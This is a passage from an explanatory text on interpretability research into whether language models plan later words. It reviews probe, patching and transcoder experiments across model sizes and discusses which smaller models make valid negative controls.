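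At this point the 1B model looks like a replication. Its circuit has fewer heads, in different layers, but that is not evidence of a different function. However, the simpler rule of naming the last place mentioned would also produce the right answer in every story so far.

To separate the two, the researcher writes a second set of stories in which the rules give different answers, such as "Anna puts her ball in the cupboard. Ben moves it to the drawer. He dusts the shelf. The ball is now in the". In each model, the researcher takes the output, on the new story, of the heads that carry the location to the end of the text, and inserts it into a run on the original story. The answer should change from "box" to "drawer" if those heads carry the ball's location, or to "shelf" if they carry the last place mentioned.

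If both models answer "drawer" in about 90 of 100 trials, their circuits have the same function, and the 1B can't be a negative control for it. But if the 7B answers "drawer" and the 1B answers "shelf", only the 7B's circuit tracks the ball. The 1B would then be a useful control, because its circuit passed the faithfulness test on the original stories without tracking anything. The 7B's 83% on those stories wouldn't be evidence of tracking either, and only the second set would support the claim that its circuit tracks the ball.

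## Planning ahead in smaller and larger models

A language model produces one token at a time, but it might select a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Researchers have looked for this kind of planning with behavioural tests, probes and interventions, often in several sizes of model from one family. The three methods sometimes give different results for the same model, so whether a sibling looks like a good negative control can depend on the method used.

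The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or only when it reached the end of the line, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that replaces the model's MLPs and breaks down their output into sparse features, 30 million in this case. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

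Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when done at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the last one, so that they led up to "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

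### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, after at least one other token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a representation of Austin might cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. That representation probably doesn't cause the "is" in between, which would follow whatever the capital was, so only the first condition holds.

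Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on sentences in which a small word has to agree with the word after it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. The test set has 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored the two groups separately. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the 14B model did so for "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between.

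A second task used word problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" when it was correct, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the two smallest models failed.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the small models failed because they couldn't do the subtraction. They supplied the verb and looked at the number each model gave next. Every model gave the right number after the right verb, and the smaller models nearly always did so even after the wrong one, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models can therefore do the subtraction, but either they don't do it before they reach the verb or the answer doesn't affect their choice of verb.

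### Why the 0.6B is a better control than the 8B

Hanna and Ameisen examined the inside of the models using a transcoder for each layer's MLP. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned word directly or responded to that word in at least five of the feature's ten strongest examples. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

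Zeroing the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them made the models much better at it, while neither had much effect on "a". Boosting the same number of random features didn't help, although zeroing random features occasionally did some harm. When the researchers boosted the planning features but held all other features fixed, performance fell as often as it rose, so most of the benefit must pass through later features, such as ones that promote "an".

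Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. They had many active planning features when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong, whereas the 14B had many in both cases. The 4B and 8B therefore seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it strongly enough. The 0.6B and 1.7B had very few planning features in either case.

The 8B is a poor negative control for the 14B, even though it often fails to write "an". Boosting the planning features found in the 8B corrects its answers, so those features are real. A researcher who used it as a control could wrongly conclude that the search for planning features produces false positives. The 0.6B is a better choice because it never writes "an", has very few planning features and can still do the subtraction. The 1.7B looks similar, but its base version sometimes writes "an", so its failure may partly come from post-training.

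The comparison is also fairer than most because all five models had the same token budget and the same kind of post-training. The transcoders have 163,840 features per layer at every model size, or 160 per residual stream dimension in the 0.6B model and 40 in the 8B model. A shortage of features would therefore be more likely to hide planning in the larger model than in the smaller one.

The quality of the transcoders could still differ. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found that the size of the effect depended mainly on the transcoder. In Qwen3 0.6B, swapping one added feature for another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, although the probability was still below 1%. With matching transcoders, the effect was larger in the 0.6B model than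 in the 1.7B model.

Even the 0.6B model may not be a completely clean negative control, since its probability of "an" could rise before "accountant" without overtaking "a". The result also may not hold for other kinds of agreement. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often.

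### Rhyming couplets in Qwen3

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, little happens at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the position in the line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound that the model must rhyme with.

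The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added strongly boosted rhyme features from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them more than random sampling would. If this were backward planning, the new words should also have made the new rhyme more likely. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then had the model complete both while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the new words hadn't made it more likely.

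The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. Some features promote a particular word, such as "night" or "dream", shortly before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued the openings of children's stories. Larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

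### Probes at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models plan rhymes at the line break, as Claude does. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, and tested the probes on the other 200.

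At each layer, they compared this probe with one trained on the first token of the second line. A higher score at the line break would mean information about the rhyme is concentrated there. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1B to 0.38 in the 27B, and its 95% confidence interval was above zero at every size. The intervals included zero in Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B and in Llama 3 from 1B to 8B, but the largest model in each of those families had a gap clearly above zero.

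By this test, the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models look like negative controls. But with 200 test couplets, the interval can extend about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, so these models could have a modest gap too. Taking the largest gap over all layers also slightly favours deeper models.

Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a negative control for the probes. They trained probes to predict later tokens in the models' continuations of 1,200 passages from the Pile. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better.

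This control shows that the probes can't predict distant tokens in ordinary text. It doesn't show that the line break contains a plan, because the first line of a couplet, unlike ordinary text, ends in a word that limits what the rhyme can be. If the line break contains information about "fright", a probe can learn to guess "night" whether or not the model has chosen it. Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention to the first rhyme word could produce their result. A closer control would use the same first lines in a prompt that doesn't ask for a rhyme. If the probe found as much information about words like "night" there, that information would come from the last word of the first line rather than from a plan for the rhyme.

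*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a similar problem with probes for options a model didn't choose. If the probe can identify the chosen option, it may be able to identify the other by elimination.

### Patching the line break

To test whether the models use the information, Ma and Rui patched the line break with activations from a prompt whose first line differed only in its last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". If the model then rhymed with "fear", it must have used the activations at the line break.

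The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair at each layer. In Gemma 3 27B, patching layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%), with rates for individual pairs from 40% to 90%. The rates for all the other models were much lower, although with so few pairs some of their intervals reached 21%.

They also patched every layer at once, both at the line break and at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often this redirected the rhyme in each family's smallest model, its largest model and one in between.

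| Model | Probe gap clearly above zero | Redirected from the last word | Redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | No | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | No | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

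Patching the last word serves as a positive control, and it fails in Qwen3 0.6B. That model rarely rhymes, so its null result at the line break is not evidence about where it stores a rhyme. (Its 7% probably reflects lines that ended in the other rhyme by chance.) This makes the 0.6B the worst control here, although it was the best one for the choice between "a" and "an". Null results in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 12B are much more informative because patching the last word works well in both.

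Ma and Rui also replaced the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. Neither replacement redirected the rhyme, so damaging the activations isn't enough to produce the effect.

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word redirects the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, close to the 63% from patching everything at the line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism even in this model, where it exists.

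### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

The evidence on whether Gemma 3 12B plans its rhymes seems mixed. The model can rhyme, and a probe can predict its rhyme from the line break, but changing the line break never changed the rhyme.

A probe can read the information at the line break in both the 12B and the 27B, but only the 27B uses it, so the probe's success isn't evidence of use in either model. The evidence for the 27B comes from patching, which changed what that model wrote, and a null result in another model doesn't undo that. If anything, the 12B result strengthens the finding by serving as a negative control, because it shows that replacing the activations at a line break doesn't redirect rhymes in every model that can rhyme.

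The same gap appears outside poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Before the model began that sentence, a probe could often predict which of four animals the model would choose, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3 8B (1 would be perfect). But when they replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

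Jacopin found the gap without using a probe. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations at a line break differed measurably depending on the word before it, but replacing them at every layer produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. In a related experiment, adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, so the intervention was strong enough to affect the text, but it didn't push the end of the line towards the new rhyme. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation of it.

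Sion cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and others, who found that probes can score highly on properties a model doesn't need for its task. Sion also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a failure to detect something as proof that it isn't there.

That warning applies to patching too. A patch at the line break leaves the last word of the first line unchanged, so a model with a usable copy of the rhyme at the line break might still follow the last word when the two disagree. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested for such a backup in Gemma 3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to one or both positions. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either position alone, but not when they blocked both. Running this test on the 12B would show whether it can also rhyme from the line break alone. If it can, the information there is a backup that the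 model doesn't normally need.

### Size and the use of the line break

In Gemma 3, patching every layer at the line break has an effect of 0% in the 12B model and 67% in the 27B model. These two sizes are the best matched in the family, so size could plausibly explain the difference, although there is only one training run of each.

Size alone can't explain the pattern across families. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B are larger than Gemma 3 27B but don't seem to use the line break. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a strong effect at the line break in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Instead of patching, they steered at a single token by adding the difference between the average activations for two rhymes. Ma and Rui got the same results from steering as from patching in the largest model of each family, so this difference in method probably doesn't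 explain why Gemma 2 9B shows the effect.

### Three verdicts on Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning emerges in Qwen3 as model size increases, while Ma and Rui find no active planning site at the line break in any Qwen3 model. These conclusions don't conflict, because in both sets of results the models look back at the first line's last word when they produce a rhyme. For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen changed features at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui also redirected the rhyme by intervening at that line's last word, succeeding in 53% of samples for the 8B model and 63% for the 14B.

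The difference is partly about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui say the model conditions on the rhyme word. The second description seems safer for couplets because the word "stayed" is already in the text, so a feature for its sound could simply record what the model has read. The choice between "a" and "an" is better evidence of planning because "accountant" doesn't appear in the sentence. Ma and Rui didn't test that task, so their null result doesn't apply to it.

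Maar and colleagues reach a third conclusion, that even the smallest of their 23 models plan. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, but this too may have changed the model's record of that word rather than a plan. Their test of backward planning is more informative. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model finish it. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance.

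This is harder to reconcile with the lack of backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in couplets, but the tests were different. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so only the words in between could favour a rhyme. But rhyming words can also share a subject, as "night", "light" and "bright" do, so a second line that merely stayed on the subject might favour the right rhyme without any planning.

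The two studies also differ on "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different answer to a question, such as "whale" instead of "elephant", and the article changed to match more often in all 23 models. Their prompts included one example with each article, and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, which would usually have contained "a". So some small models that always write "a" with Hanna and Ameisen's prompt might write "an" with the one Maar and colleagues used. Maar and colleagues tested no models below 1 billion parameters, so a researcher who wants to use Qwen3 0.6B as a negative control should first try it with their prompt.
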